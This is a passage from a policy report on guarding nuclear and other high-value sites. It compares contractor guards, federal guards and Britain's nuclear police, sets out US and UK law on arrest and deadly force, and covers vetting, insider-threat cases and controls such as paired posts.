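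The unions warned GAO that strikes were possible at Pantex, Savannah River and Y-12 when their agreements expired in 2012. The three sites had 1,532 officers, almost two-thirds of the total. If all of them had gone on strike at once, using every supervisor at the six sites and every convoy agent would have provided only 739 replacements. Senators at the 2010 hearing liked the idea of all the union agreements expiring on the same date because it would make pay and pensions easier to standardize, but it would also make simultaneous strikes more likely. DOE could get most of the benefit by standardizing the terms and staggering the dates.

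The Department of Energy now includes strikes in its emergency planning. Its *Protective Force Contingency Planning Technical Standard* (2014) recommends taking at least a year, when time permits, to plan for, train and assemble a replacement force. It advises sites to reduce their posts to the minimum and fill them with supervisors, managers and qualified non-union staff, including some from other sites. A 2019 revision added that the plan should spell out the change in risk and that a federal official must accept it, which is an improvement on 1989. But the standard is only guidance unless a contract or another order makes it binding, and the replacements still come from the same small pool.

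At Y-12, one company supplied the guards while another ran the plant and maintained its cameras and sensors. After three peace activists cut through the fences in July 2012 and reached a uranium storage building, the NNSA put the guards under the plant's operator. That brought guards and equipment under one management without making the guards federal employees. A new operator chosen by the NNSA took over both Pantex and Y-12 in 2014, and the agency picked a different company for Pantex in 2024. Because contracts change hands, guards can keep the same post through several employers, which makes pensions that move with them valuable.

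Making the guards federal employees wouldn't protect a plant from strikes by its other workers. In 2015 Pantex's production workers walked out while the guards stayed on duty. According to POGO's *Massive Worker Strike at Pantex Should Ring Alarms in DC*, the guards lost critical support staff, and the plant's fire department had about half its minimum staffing. A site that federalized only its guards would still need a plan to keep its alarms maintained and its fire department staffed during a strike.

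### Britain's nuclear police

The Energy Act 2004 created the UK's Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which began work in April 2005. It replaced a force that belonged to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a government body that ran nuclear sites itself. The act moved the officers to a separate organization and made a new body, the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, responsible for maintaining the force and its budget. A chief constable directs the officers, and the government's energy department oversees the authority. The inspectors who examine ordinary British police forces also inspect the constabulary. The authority must report to Parliament, and did so in July with its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

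Site operators pay for most of the policing they receive, but they don't employ or command the officers, who are armed, unlike most British police. An operator can't tell an officer to ignore a rule that is slowing down production, or replace the force with a cheaper bidder.

In March 2026 the Civil Nuclear Constabulary had more than 1,800 officers and staff at 13 sites in England and Scotland, the UK Defence Journal reported. The number of officers had grown by more than 10 percent in six years, according to News & Star's *Officer numbers rise at Civil Nuclear Constabulary* (2026). The force also provides more than 60 percent of the armed officers whom the UK can send to reinforce other police forces in a major incident. Guards from six separate contractors would find it much harder to do this, since they have different equipment and no police powers away from their sites. A national emergency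 could call officers away when nuclear sites also need them, though the force says it keeps up its round-the-clock protection while officers are deployed elsewhere.

The Energy Act 2023 let the Civil Nuclear Constabulary work outside the civil nuclear industry, with the government's consent. Langford (2026), in *Nuclear police costs rise as stress cases nearly double*, reported that the force took over guarding four non-nuclear energy sites in 2025–26 and took on the Ministry of Defence Police officers who had guarded them. It was also withdrawing from older nuclear sites that no longer needed armed police. The police authority wants the force to expand further, and the chief constable, Simon Chesterman, said in a Constabulary statement that it had shown it could protect new kinds of critical infrastructure.

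This wider role lets officers move to another site without changing employer when theirs closes, which solves a problem every specialist force has. It also makes the force more expensive to run. Spending rose by 16 percent in a year, from £154.1 million to £178.7 million, and about four-fifths of the increase was pay, including the cost of the transferred officers. The new total comes to about £99,000 per officer and staff member. The American request of about $313,000 per guard is much higher, but it covers different equipment and facilities and is divided by the number of guards alone, so the difference doesn't prove that the police model is cheaper.

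Recruitment has not kept up. Pay costs in 2025–26 were lower than forecast because posts were vacant and fewer new officers than expected entered training. Reported cases of workplace stress rose from 29 to 54. Langford called it a year of expansion, closures and reorganization, any of which might have contributed. The rise could also mean that more people are willing to report stress. But a force that takes on new sites while short of recruits has to give its existing officers more work.

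Pensions have caused trouble in Britain too. A 2013 law set a normal pension age of 60 for members of police forces and linked it to the state pension age for most other public employees. The government did not count the Civil Nuclear Constabulary as a police force for this purpose, and the officers' staff association lost a High Court challenge to that decision in 2016. This left armed officers facing careers into their late sixties. Government employment therefore doesn't guarantee the early retirement American guards had hoped for, which depends on how the law classifies the job. British officers also can't strike, so they have less leverage than the guards at Pantex had.

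Operators that have to pay for policing can also press for less of it. In 2026 Nuclear Transport Solutions, a state-owned company that moves nuclear material, proposed ending mandatory armed police escorts where they bring no "proportionate security benefit". The proposal responded to a government review of nuclear regulation, according to nuclear-news' *Plans to reduce armed Civil Nuclear Constabulary escorts* (2026). nuclear-news' *Nuclear waste armed guards face cuts under cost-saving plan* (2026) reports that the aim is to save millions of pounds and that the authorities insist there is no risk. Former officer Matt Okuhara called it a bad idea because thieves could use the material in a dirty bomb.

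Nuclear shipments range from enriched uranium to used gloves, so it makes sense to match the escort to the load. The risk is that whoever pays for the escort also decides which loads are dangerous. The British system partly protects against this, because escorts are mandatory and the company has to persuade the government to change the rule. A site that hires its own guards can often cut them with a new contract.

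### Which model suits which site

Contractors fit best where the mission is likely to change or end within a few years, because a company can hire and dismiss people faster than a government can. They also suit an owner whose one unusual site needs guards who know it better than any national force would. The owner has to be able to judge the guards' performance for itself, which DOE could not do at Los Alamos in 1989. It should write pensions and alternative jobs for older officers into the contract, and have a tested replacement force ready before each union agreement expires. An owner that can't replace its guards for several weeks should not rely on a workforce that may strike.

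Federal employees make the most sense for a permanent mission whose failure would be a national disaster, especially one that crosses many jurisdictions. A government should preferably choose this model when it first sets up a force, because it then has no existing officers whose jobs and pensions are at risk, and it can recruit people young enough to complete 20 years of service. Converting a working force would take years and could drive out experienced officers. A government that does convert one should settle pay, pensions and officers' right to keep their jobs before it announces the change.

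A dedicated police force is a good choice when several companies own sites that face the same threat, and the government doesn't want each company to decide how much armed protection to buy. The force needs enough sites to fill a training program and give officers somewhere to move when one closes. Britain's force has 13 sites. A country with only one or two would probably do better to assign part of an existing police or military force to them. The government also has to protect the force's budget from the operators who pay for it, and keep other emergencies from drawing away officers the sites need.

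A site can also split the work. British operators already use police for armed response and their own staff for gates and searches, and one of the NNSA's 2008 options would have federalized only some armed positions. Splitting the work limits spending on the more expensive employees, but it gives the site two chains of command. During its strike, Pantex had to improvise a second chain of command with unarmed supervisors. A site that plans to mix employers should decide in advance who commands everyone in an attack, and practice working under that command.

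## Legal authority to carry weapons and use deadly force

The law that applies to guards depends partly on who employs them. Suppose an unarmed intruder who has threatened nobody is running with the asset toward a car outside the fence, and the guards can see that they won't catch him on foot. Whether they may shoot him depends on where the site is and what he is carrying.

### Guards at DOE sites

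Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Secretary of Energy authorize the department's employees and contractors to carry firearms on duty (Department of Energy, 2015). The section, as printed in the U.S. Code, also lets them make arrests without a warrant, but only for crimes under the act and crimes involving federal property in the custody of the government or its contractors. A contractor's guard may arrest only a person who is in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it.

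The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (10 CFR 1047) lists the crimes for which Department of Energy (DOE) guards may make arrests. A guard may arrest someone for a felony, such as sabotage or the theft of government property worth more than $100, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed it. Misdemeanors, such as trespassing at a DOE site, must happen in the guard's presence. Guards must hand the person over to federal agents or local police as soon as practicable. State crimes are not on the list, so guards can make arrests for them only under the state's own law or as deputies. Only guards who are federal employees may make arrests under the federal law against assaulting an officer, so a convoy agent can use that law if an intruder punches the agent, but a contractor's guard at Pantex needs other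 grounds.

The same rules define deadly force as force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious injury. Guards may use it only when lesser means have failed or can't reasonably work, and only for one of five purposes:

- to defend themselves against imminent death or serious injury
- to prevent a serious crime that puts other people in such danger
- to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of a nuclear weapon or explosive device
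- to prevent the same acts against plutonium or enriched uranium, in an area or shipment that holds at least a Category II quantity
- to catch someone who has committed one of these offenses, or who is escaping with a weapon or otherwise poses a serious threat

The guards may shoot the running man if he has taken plutonium from such an area and nothing less will stop him. They must shout a warning first if they can, but may not fire warning shots. The quantity limit applies to the material in the area, so the rule could cover a thief who took only one small container.

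DOE states in a footnote that it considers these offenses to pose a significant threat of death or serious injury. The wording closely follows the Supreme Court's test in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), which bars police from shooting a fleeing suspect who poses no such threat. Because DOE has already decided that a plutonium thief is dangerous, a guard doesn't have to work out in a few seconds what the thief might do with the material.

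The exception is narrow. If the man is carrying classified weapon designs, the guards may arrest him, but the list doesn't let them shoot him to save the documents, even though protecting classified matter is part of their job. If Congress extended such powers to guards protecting AI model weights, it would have to consider the same distinction between arrest and deadly force. At the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stockpile, DOE's guards may use deadly force only to protect people, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (1991). Their arrest powers are broader and extend to federal crimes in general. Another section of the U.S. Code gives arrest powers to contractors' guards at NASA, so Congress has been willing to give private guards federal powers outside the nuclear field.

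### Guards at commercial reactors

The NRC requires plant owners to train armed guards to impede sabotage with "force sufficient to counter the force directed at that person". According to the eCFR, this includes deadly force when a guard reasonably believes it necessary for self-defense or the defense of others, or when state or federal law otherwise allows it. If a man is running but directing no force at anyone, the NRC's rule alone gives guards no grounds to shoot him.

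The NRC explained similar wording in a 1978 proposed rule for private plants with weapons-grade material, and later sent that explanation to an industry group (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980). It wrote that the rule does not call on a guard to use force if the intruder uses none, and that the guard, not a supervisor or employer, decides whether to shoot. The NRC also did not intend to override state law, and an owner who thought the instruction was illegal in its state could ask for an exemption. Guards at those private plants thus had narrower authority than DOE's guards now have when protecting the same kind of material.

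In the 1980 letter, the NRC's chairman, John Ahearne, doubted that guards needed more legal protection. By 2003 the agency had asked Congress for a law authorizing deadly force to protect the plants, but Congress had not passed one, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003). NRC officials feared that guards who were unsure of their rights would hesitate. In seven of the 80 exercise reports that GAO reviewed, the NRC found that guards had misunderstood or misapplied its guidance on deadly force. The problem may have been larger, because the guards were responding to hypothetical cases without the fear and confusion of a real attack.

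Guards interviewed for POGO's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* had the same worry. One said that a guard who fires is "on your own and you'll need a good lawyer". POGO argued that if a suicidal terrorist jumped the fence and ran toward the spent fuel with a backpack that might contain explosives, a guard could only watch and report. This seems too strong, because a guard who reasonably believes that the bag holds a bomb can claim to be defending other people. If the bag turned out to hold leaflets, though, the guard might have to convince a jury that the belief was reasonable.

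State laws differ. According to the text of the requirement on FindLaw, an owner's contingency plan must discuss the state laws that affect its response, such as those on deadly force. In 2003 GAO reported that New Hampshire did not allow guards to use deadly force if they could safely retreat, while Virginia and Michigan had no statute on the question and left it to the courts. Some of these laws have since changed. For example, New Hampshire dropped the duty to retreat in 2011 for people who are anywhere they have a right to be.

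Arizona gives armed guards at commercial nuclear plants broader authority to use deadly force than its ordinary rule allows. The ordinary rule, *Justification; use of deadly physical force* in the Arizona Revised Statutes, permits deadly force only against unlawful deadly force. The Arizona Legislature's *Use of force; armed nuclear security guards* also lets these guards use it to prevent certain crimes, including terrorism, arson of a structure and the two more serious degrees of burglary. They may use lesser force to stop trespassing, and *Detention authority; armed nuclear security guards* lets them hold people suspected of many of these crimes for a reasonable time.

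Even this law probably wouldn't let a guard shoot the running man. An unarmed person who breaks into a nonresidential building in Arizona to steal generally commits third-degree burglary, which is not on the list. The law suits a reactor, where the main danger is sabotage, better than it suits a store of valuable material.

### Weapons that a state forbids

Federal rules can require guards to carry particular weapons. At private sites with Category I material, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* requires every member of the tactical response team to carry a 9mm semiautomatic pistol. All but one must also carry a shotgun or semiautomatic rifle, and the remaining member must carry a rifle of at least .30 caliber. An owner could have trouble equipping such a team in a state that bans some semiautomatic rifles or large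 magazines.

In 2005 Congress added section 161A to the Atomic Energy Act, letting the NRC authorize a licensee's guards to have and use weapons that state law, local law or certain federal laws would otherwise prohibit. These include machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and large-capacity magazines. The guards must protect a site or property that the NRC has designated, complete any required training and pass a fingerprint-based background check. People whom other laws bar from having guns, such as most convicted felons, remain barred.

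Detailed regulations followed 18 years later in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023), which created two kinds of permission. The first, "stand-alone preemption authority", lets guards carry weapons that state or local law forbids. The second also covers "enhanced weapons", meaning machine guns and short-barreled rifles and shotguns. Before the rule was ready, ten licensees at eight sites had asked for the first kind. Two licensees at one site withdrew, and the NRC approved the other eight licensees by separate orders in 2015 and 2016.

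Not every licensee can apply. The eCFR lists the eligible classes, which include power reactors, and leaves other licensees under the earlier requirements.

Section 161A covers which weapons a guard may have and use, but not when a guard may shoot someone. Even a guard with a federally authorized machine gun needs a justification for firing it, usually under state law.

### Private guards elsewhere

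Most states license guard companies or individual guards, and an armed guard usually needs a separate firearm permit. These licenses and permits generally don't confer police powers. GAO found in 2003 that guards at nuclear plants in most states had only the arrest authority of any citizen. Under common law, a citizen may generally arrest someone when there is probable cause to believe the person is committing or has committed a felony in the citizen's presence. South Carolina was an exception, giving guards powers on plant property similar to those of local police.

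The usual American rule is that people may use reasonable force to protect property, but deadly force only to protect life. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it badly wounded a man who had broken in to steal old bottles and jars. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld a $30,000 award to the burglar. By the same principle, a data center guard may not shoot a fleeing thief to recover a storage drive, however valuable its data. The guard may chase the thief, call the police and write down the license plate.

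Texas is the best-known exception. Its penal code allows deadly force to prevent burglary or nighttime theft, and to stop someone who is fleeing with the property immediately afterwards. The person using it must reasonably believe that deadly force is immediately necessary, and that either nothing else would protect or recover the property or using less force would expose someone to a serious risk of death or injury. The code extends this to another person's property when the owner has asked for protection, so it can cover a hired guard.

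If the running man broke into a building to steal the drive, a Texas guard might therefore be justified in shooting him, even in daylight. A jury might disagree if the police were close behind the car or the guard could easily have blocked the gate. GAO noted that the state's exception also covers nuclear plants, so a reactor guard in Texas has broader authority to protect property than one in Arizona, despite Arizona's special law.

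### Britain's nuclear police

Officers of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary have a constable's powers at the nuclear sites they protect and within five kilometers of them. They keep those powers anywhere in Great Britain when pursuing someone they reasonably believe has stolen nuclear material. According to the constabulary's guidance, they may also stop and search people and vehicles under specific laws. Guards employed by American contractors generally have to leave more of this work to the police.

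British law doesn't list assets that officers may use deadly force to protect. In England and Wales, the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows force that is "reasonable in the circumstances" to prevent a crime or make an arrest, and Scottish common law is broadly similar. Human rights law is stricter about lethal force, which must be absolutely necessary to defend someone from violence, make a lawful arrest, prevent an escape or put down a riot. In *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that police may not shoot a suspect who poses no danger and isn't suspected of a violent crime, even if he would otherwise escape.

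If the fleeing man has plutonium, a British officer who shot him would have to show that letting him go endangered lives. That is plausible, since someone could use the material in a weapon, but the argument would be weaker if he had only a tiny quantity or if armed officers could follow his car and stop it safely. DOE has already made most of this judgment for its guards, while the British officer has to make it on the spot and defend it afterwards.

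### Who answers for a mistake

| | What the unarmed man has | May the guard shoot? | Who may face a claim if the guard was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE contractor guard | Plutonium from an area with at least a Category II quantity | Yes, if nothing less will stop him | The guard and the guard company |
| Commercial reactor guard | Plant equipment whose loss endangers nobody | Generally no, but possibly in Texas | The guard and the employer |
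| Private guard at a data center | A storage drive | Generally no, but possibly in Texas | The guard, the guard company and perhaps its client |
| British nuclear police officer | Plutonium | Only if his escape would endanger life | The officer and the police authority |

A reasonable mistake is often lawful, because most of these rules depend on what the guard reasonably believed. A guard who shoots a man carrying an empty container may be justified if the container looked full and came from a plutonium vault. An unreasonable mistake can lead to a lawsuit, in which the employer can pay the damages, and to criminal charges, for which the guard would have to serve any prison sentence personally.

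A guard's employer matters most in civil cases. Someone injured by an on-duty federal employee generally has to sue the government instead of the employee, but the law that requires this excludes contractors. A federal convoy agent therefore has protection that a contractor's guard at Pantex lacks. If the Pantex guard shot someone, the guard and the company could argue that section 161k authorized the shooting, but they might have to do so in court. Arizona's law bars civil liability for reactor guards whose conduct was justified, though a guard may still have to go through a trial to establish whether it was.

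British officers can face prosecution, and injured people or their families can seek damages from the police authority as the officers' employer. Under Schedule 10 of the *Energy Act 2004*, the authority has no Crown immunity. The two cases can have different results because an officer's honest but mistaken belief in a threat can support self-defense in a criminal trial even if the belief was unreasonable, while in a civil case it must also be reasonable. The House of Lords confirmed the civil rule in 2008 in a lawsuit over an unarmed man whom Sussex police had shot during a raid.

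Planners can also be at fault. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which soldiers had shot dead three unarmed members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed the three were about to set off a bomb, but still found that the government had violated the right to life, partly because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation.

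Guards can also face consequences for not shooting. DOE's rule permits them to shoot in certain circumstances but doesn't require it. When the three peace activists reached Y-12's uranium storage building in 2012, the first guard to confront them judged that they were protesters and didn't shoot. Nobody was hurt, but the guard later lost his job over his handling of the intrusion.

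## Vetting guards and limiting what one guard can do

The rules on deadly force are written for guards who are loyal to the site. A disloyal guard can do more damage than almost any other employee, because the job comes with keys, a weapon and knowledge of patrol times and routes. Colleagues also expect to see guards in odd places at odd hours, so behavior that would look suspicious in other employees looks normal in a guard. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) quotes a senior Russian nuclear security manager who called guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries".

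Sites vet guards by checking, before and during employment, whether they are trustworthy. Sites also arrange the work so that an untrustworthy guard who passes vetting can't do much harm alone.

### What the checks look for

Employers first confirm applicants' identities, then check for criminal records. State license checks for ordinary guards go little further. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) also requires plants to look into applicants' past jobs, credit and reputation. In guidance for its reviewers, the NRC (2016) explains that investigators look for past actions that indicate how trustworthy a person is now.

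DOE requires much more of the guards who protect Category I material. They need a Q clearance, which allows access to top-secret nuclear information and is granted after a government investigation of their history, finances and foreign contacts. They must also join the Human Reliability Program, which covers everyone who handles, moves or protects this material. *Human Reliability Program* (10 CFR 712) requires any doubt to count against the applicant and lets DOE reject someone over a problem that clearance officials have already resolved in the person's favor.

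The program also includes a psychological test and an interview with a psychologist. Guards repeat the interview every year and the test every third year. A doctor examines them yearly for conditions that could affect their judgment or ability to do the job. They must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and anyone off sick for five days in a row must see the program's medical staff before returning to normal duties. Power plants assess everyone's psychology at the start, but repeat the assessment only for certain jobs, such as supervising guards or searching people for weapons.

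DOE tests everyone in the program for drugs and alcohol at the start, then at random at least once every 12 months. A guard who doesn't appear within two hours of a summons is treated as having refused the test. A guard whose breath alcohol reads 0.02 percent or higher, a threshold well below the usual drunk-driving limit, is sent home for at least 24 hours. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible.

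Power plants follow Part 26 of the same title, which requires the number of random tests each year to be at least half the number of workers. Because workers are picked at random, some are picked twice, and at that rate about six in ten would go a whole year without a random test.

The last stage, continuous observation, continues for as long as the guard has the job. DOE supervisors review each guard every year and must report warning signs, including money trouble, uncontrolled anger, deceit and unusual stress. Guards must report such signs in themselves and in colleagues. A supervisor who reasonably believes that a guard is unreliable must immediately take the guard off sensitive work and out of the areas that hold the material, even with an escort.

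The military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people whose duties involve nuclear weapons, the systems that control them or weapons material. ClearanceJobs (2025) describes it as closely related to DOE's program. The military program relies heavily on commanders, medical staff and colleagues to notice problems. When GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) reviewed it, the Pentagon was rewriting the program's rules to make the screening criteria more specific, put more emphasis on reports from colleagues and address the need for periodic reinvestigation.

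| | DOE Human Reliability Program | NRC access and fitness rules | Military Personnel Reliability Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | People who handle, move or protect Category I material or nuclear explosives | People who enter a plant's protected area without an escort | People with duties involving nuclear weapons, their control systems or weapons material |
| Checks at the start | Q clearance, medical examination, psychological test and interview, drug and alcohol tests | Background investigation, psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests | Security investigation, review of medical and personnel records, interview |
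| Random drug tests | Everyone at least once a year | Enough tests for half the workforce each year | Random military testing |
| Later reviews | Full recertification every year | Supervisor's review every year, records check every three or five years | Continuous evaluation |
| Published results | No removal rate in the rule | Yearly test results, with under 1 percent failing | About 4 percent removed a year in the mid-1970s |

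The military figure comes from Pentagon reports of removing about 5,000 of roughly 120,000 people a year, half a century ago, when drug use in the armed forces was common. A program that removes 1 percent of its guards may have recruited well, or it may be missing problems. The removal rate also doesn't show how many of the people removed were dangerous, or how many dangerous people stayed.

### What vetting misses

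Some people are trustworthy when they are hired and change later. Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful regional official and brother of the Afghan president, was killed in 2011 by his main security guard, who had worked with the family for seven years. Others pass checks that should have caught them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie detector tests while spying for Moscow.

Continuous observation should catch people who change after they are vetted, but it depends on colleagues reporting what they see. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He had unescorted access, though not to the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported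 him. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

Supervisors may also find it easier to pass on a problem employee than to remove one. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, he had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors for years. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, the Army needed psychiatrists, and his superiors at Walter Reed hospital knew he would soon move to another base. His written reviews stayed positive. A guard company short of staff has similar reasons to keep a worrying guard, or to let one transfer to another site without mentioning the concerns.

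Warning signs can seem more useful than they are. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had already worried supervisors or coworkers. But the study covered only saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many employees worried their colleagues and did nothing wrong.

The NNSA held more than 80 percent of the positions in DOE's program, and its service center carried out over 9,000 security reviews a year for the program, according to NNSA's *Personnel Security Program*, a page archived in 2009. Suppose ten of 9,000 people intended harm, and a year's reviews caught eight of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of everyone else. The reviews would flag about 188 people, 180 of them harmless.

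DOE's rule allows for such mistakes. A temporary removal is a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and is not in itself grounds for loss of pay. This also makes it easier for guards to report a colleague's drinking, because doing so won't necessarily end the colleague's career. But a guard who fears losing the job may still hide an illness. Strict programs also take up a lot of staff time. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* reported that the Pentagon and the services had changed their reliability programs to reduce the administrative burden.

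### How often guards are the culprits

*Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a RAND study for DOE, reported that guards were responsible for 41 percent of the crimes against guarded targets, the most quoted figure on guards as offenders. Almost no public record existed of insider crimes at nuclear sites, so the study used crimes elsewhere that seemed comparable, including bank robberies, thefts from armored-car companies and museums, and a few cases of sabotage.

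The study started with 97 incidents from earlier RAND databases, press reports and other public sources. The researchers excluded 22, mostly because the public record was too thin or the case was unsolved, and another 13 because the victims, mostly armored-car companies and banks, would not cooperate. Insiders worked with outsiders in 32 of the remaining 62 crimes, with other insiders in 12 and alone in 18.

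Hoffman and colleagues don't state how many of the 62 targets had guards, but it was probably 37. Guards took part in 15 crimes: nine with outsiders, two by groups of insiders and four by insiders acting alone. Fifteen is 41 percent of 37. The cases were not a random sample, and the researchers warned that their results describe only the cases they had collected. Even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

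The 41 percent is also a share of insider crimes, so it doesn't mean that guards commit 41 percent of all thefts at guarded sites. Nor does it show that guards are less honest than other employees, because that depends on how many of the employees were guards:

| Guards' share of the workforce | How likely a guard was to offend, compared with another employee |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | About six times as likely |
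| 40 percent | About equally likely |
| 70 percent | Less than a third as likely |

The study doesn't give the guards' share, but at least ten of the 15 cases involved armored-car guards or drivers. Hoffman and colleagues noted that guards make up most of the staff at such companies. An earlier RAND study found guards involved in 36 percent of insider crimes at guarded targets, but it used one of the same databases as the 1990 study, so it doesn't independently confirm the 41 percent.

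The individual cases are more useful than the percentage because they show how guards used their access. One Chicago guard persuaded the two colleagues on duty at an armored-car company to leave the building, then let in six accomplices, who took $4.3 million from the vault. Another guard planned the theft of $11 million with four friends, then claimed that gunmen had surprised him while he was watching television in his company's warehouse. A third, working with the Puerto Rican separatist group Los Macheteros, tied up two coworkers and left with $7 million.

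Museums had similar losses. One guard who had passed a thorough background check stole historical objects with two accomplices to pay for drugs. Another took gold coins and jewelry from a temporary storage locker while his museum was being renovated. One museum's chief of security sent his staff away so he could carry out Monet paintings worth $1 million. He later brought them back and claimed that he had talked the thieves into returning them. His successor suspected that he had wanted to look like a hero.

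Money was the main motive in most of the 62 crimes, including those that helped political extremists. Among insiders whose length of employment was known, 46 percent had worked for the employer more than three years. A check at hiring would have been out of date by then, which supports the yearly reviews in DOE's program.

Nobody knows how often guards at the best-protected sites turn against them. Calculating the rate would require counting every offense, including undetected thefts, and all the years that guards have worked without committing one. Even if 2,300 guards, about the number at DOE's six main sites in 2008, had worked for 20 years without a single theft, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one theft every seven years across the whole force, which would be far too often for nuclear material.

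### Limiting what one guard can do

Before managers add a new kind of position to the Human Reliability Program, DOE's rule requires them to look for physical or administrative controls that would make the addition unnecessary, and to use those controls if practicable. A guard who can't reach the material alone needs less trust than one who can. The proposed SL5 standard for facilities that hold model weights similarly ties the depth of each vetting tier to what a person can reach.

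The person who controls the keys should not also guard the vault, and the person who hires guards should not also check their backgrounds. At one armored-car company, a newly promoted guard captain processed his own son's job application under a false name because the son had a criminal record in another state. The two later robbed one of the company's trucks. If a separate office had taken the son's fingerprints, it would probably have found the record.

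Guards who watch for theft should not also control the records that would reveal thefts by guards. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Someone outside the guard force should keep the site's door and alarm logs.

Rotating guards between posts makes it harder for a guard to arrange a theft with a regular partner or to hide one that takes several visits. After baggage handlers smuggled cocaine on an airline's flights from Colombia, the airline dismissed the security company that had guarded its aircraft there and began moving guards so that none stayed in one position for more than a month. A guard who has worked every post knows the whole site, but managers can reduce this risk by rotating guards within one area and announcing assignments at short notice.

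**Paired posts.** If two guards must be present, one can't act without deceiving, overpowering or recruiting the other. The electronics company whose guard helped steal $2.7 million of microchips no longer lets guards work alone. But the Chicago guard sent his colleagues away, and the guard working with Los Macheteros overpowered two of his. Pairing therefore works only if neither guard can send the other away and someone elsewhere finds out quickly when one leaves or stops answering.

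Guards can also conspire. In October 1984, two Sikh bodyguards shot and killed Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, months after she ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she thought this would undermine her claim to be secular. Removing guards because of their religion would have been unfair to the loyal ones and would not have protected her from a traitor of another faith. A better safeguard would have been to ensure that she was never alone with only one or two armed guards.

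By RAND's counts, 20 of the 62 crimes, or 32 percent, involved more than one insider. Groups of insiders committed 12 of these without outsiders, and several insiders worked with outsiders in the other eight. Bunn and Sagan cite the same study for a lower estimate, that conspiracies among insiders made up about 10 percent of the crimes.

Criminals can also force honest people to cooperate. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast by taking hostage the families of two managers, who had to act together to open the vault. A court later acquitted one of the managers of taking part. A two-person rule offers little protection if thieves can coerce both people at once. A site can make that harder by choosing the pair at random just before the shift, or by requiring someone at another location to approve the opening.

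**Separate alarm monitoring.** Hoffman and colleagues judged that the lack of an alarm monitored from outside the building had contributed to eight crimes. In three of the cases involving outsiders, a guard left alone with the valuables had let the thieves in. An alarm that rings only at that guard's desk would not have helped. Commercial reactors have two alarm stations, so operators at each can notice if the other fails or goes unusually quiet. A data center could send its alarms to a company that doesn't employ its guards.

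**Weapons control.** Sites can issue weapons at the start of a shift, count them and the ammunition at the end, and have someone other than the user check them back in. After at least 50 Marines stole an estimated $500,000 of equipment, a Marine base adopted a similar rule that required more than one person to check equipment out and barred those people from being on duty when it came back. These controls make weapons harder to steal, but they can't stop a guard from misusing a rifle during a shift. The remaining protection is to give no one both a weapon and the ability to open the vault. In an emergency, the alarm station could unlock the door for the responders.

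### Do more guards mean more insiders?

All of these measures except rotation tend to need more people. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards after the September 2001 attacks could make nuclear sites less secure. A larger force is more likely to include someone who will help attackers, guards may do less because they expect others to act, and people may take more risks at a site that feels safer.

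Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated these three effects. Security rose as the force grew, then fell before reaching the target, mainly because of insiders. Guards who relied on each other made this worse. The result depends on the assumption that the capacity to supervise and check guards stays fixed as the force grows, so each new guard receives less scrutiny. A site that expanded its vetting staff along with its guard force would have less of this problem.

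The effect of numbers alone is easy to calculate. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, and a site has ten round-the-clock posts where a single guard could let a thief in. It employs 52 guards to fill them, so the chance that at least one is an insider of this kind is 1 − 0.999⁵², or 5.1 percent. Doubling every post takes 103 guards and raises the chance to 9.8 percent. But a lone insider can no longer act without the partner, so what matters is the chance that the site has two, or that one can recruit another:

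| Guard force | At least one insider | Insiders able to act |
|---|---|---|
| 52 guards, single posts | 5.1 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 103 guards, paired posts, no recruiting | 9.8 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 103 guards, paired posts, one insider in three recruits the partner | 9.8 percent | 3.6 percent |
| 103 guards, paired posts, half of insiders recruit the partner | 9.8 percent | 5.1 percent |

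The figures for pairs slightly overstate the risk, because they count any two insiders as able to act even if they never share a shift. So pairing reduces the risk unless about half of insiders can win over their partners. In the RAND cases, a third of the crimes involved more than one insider, but many of those insiders had chosen their accomplices. A guard whose partner changes every shift has a harder time recruiting an accomplice.

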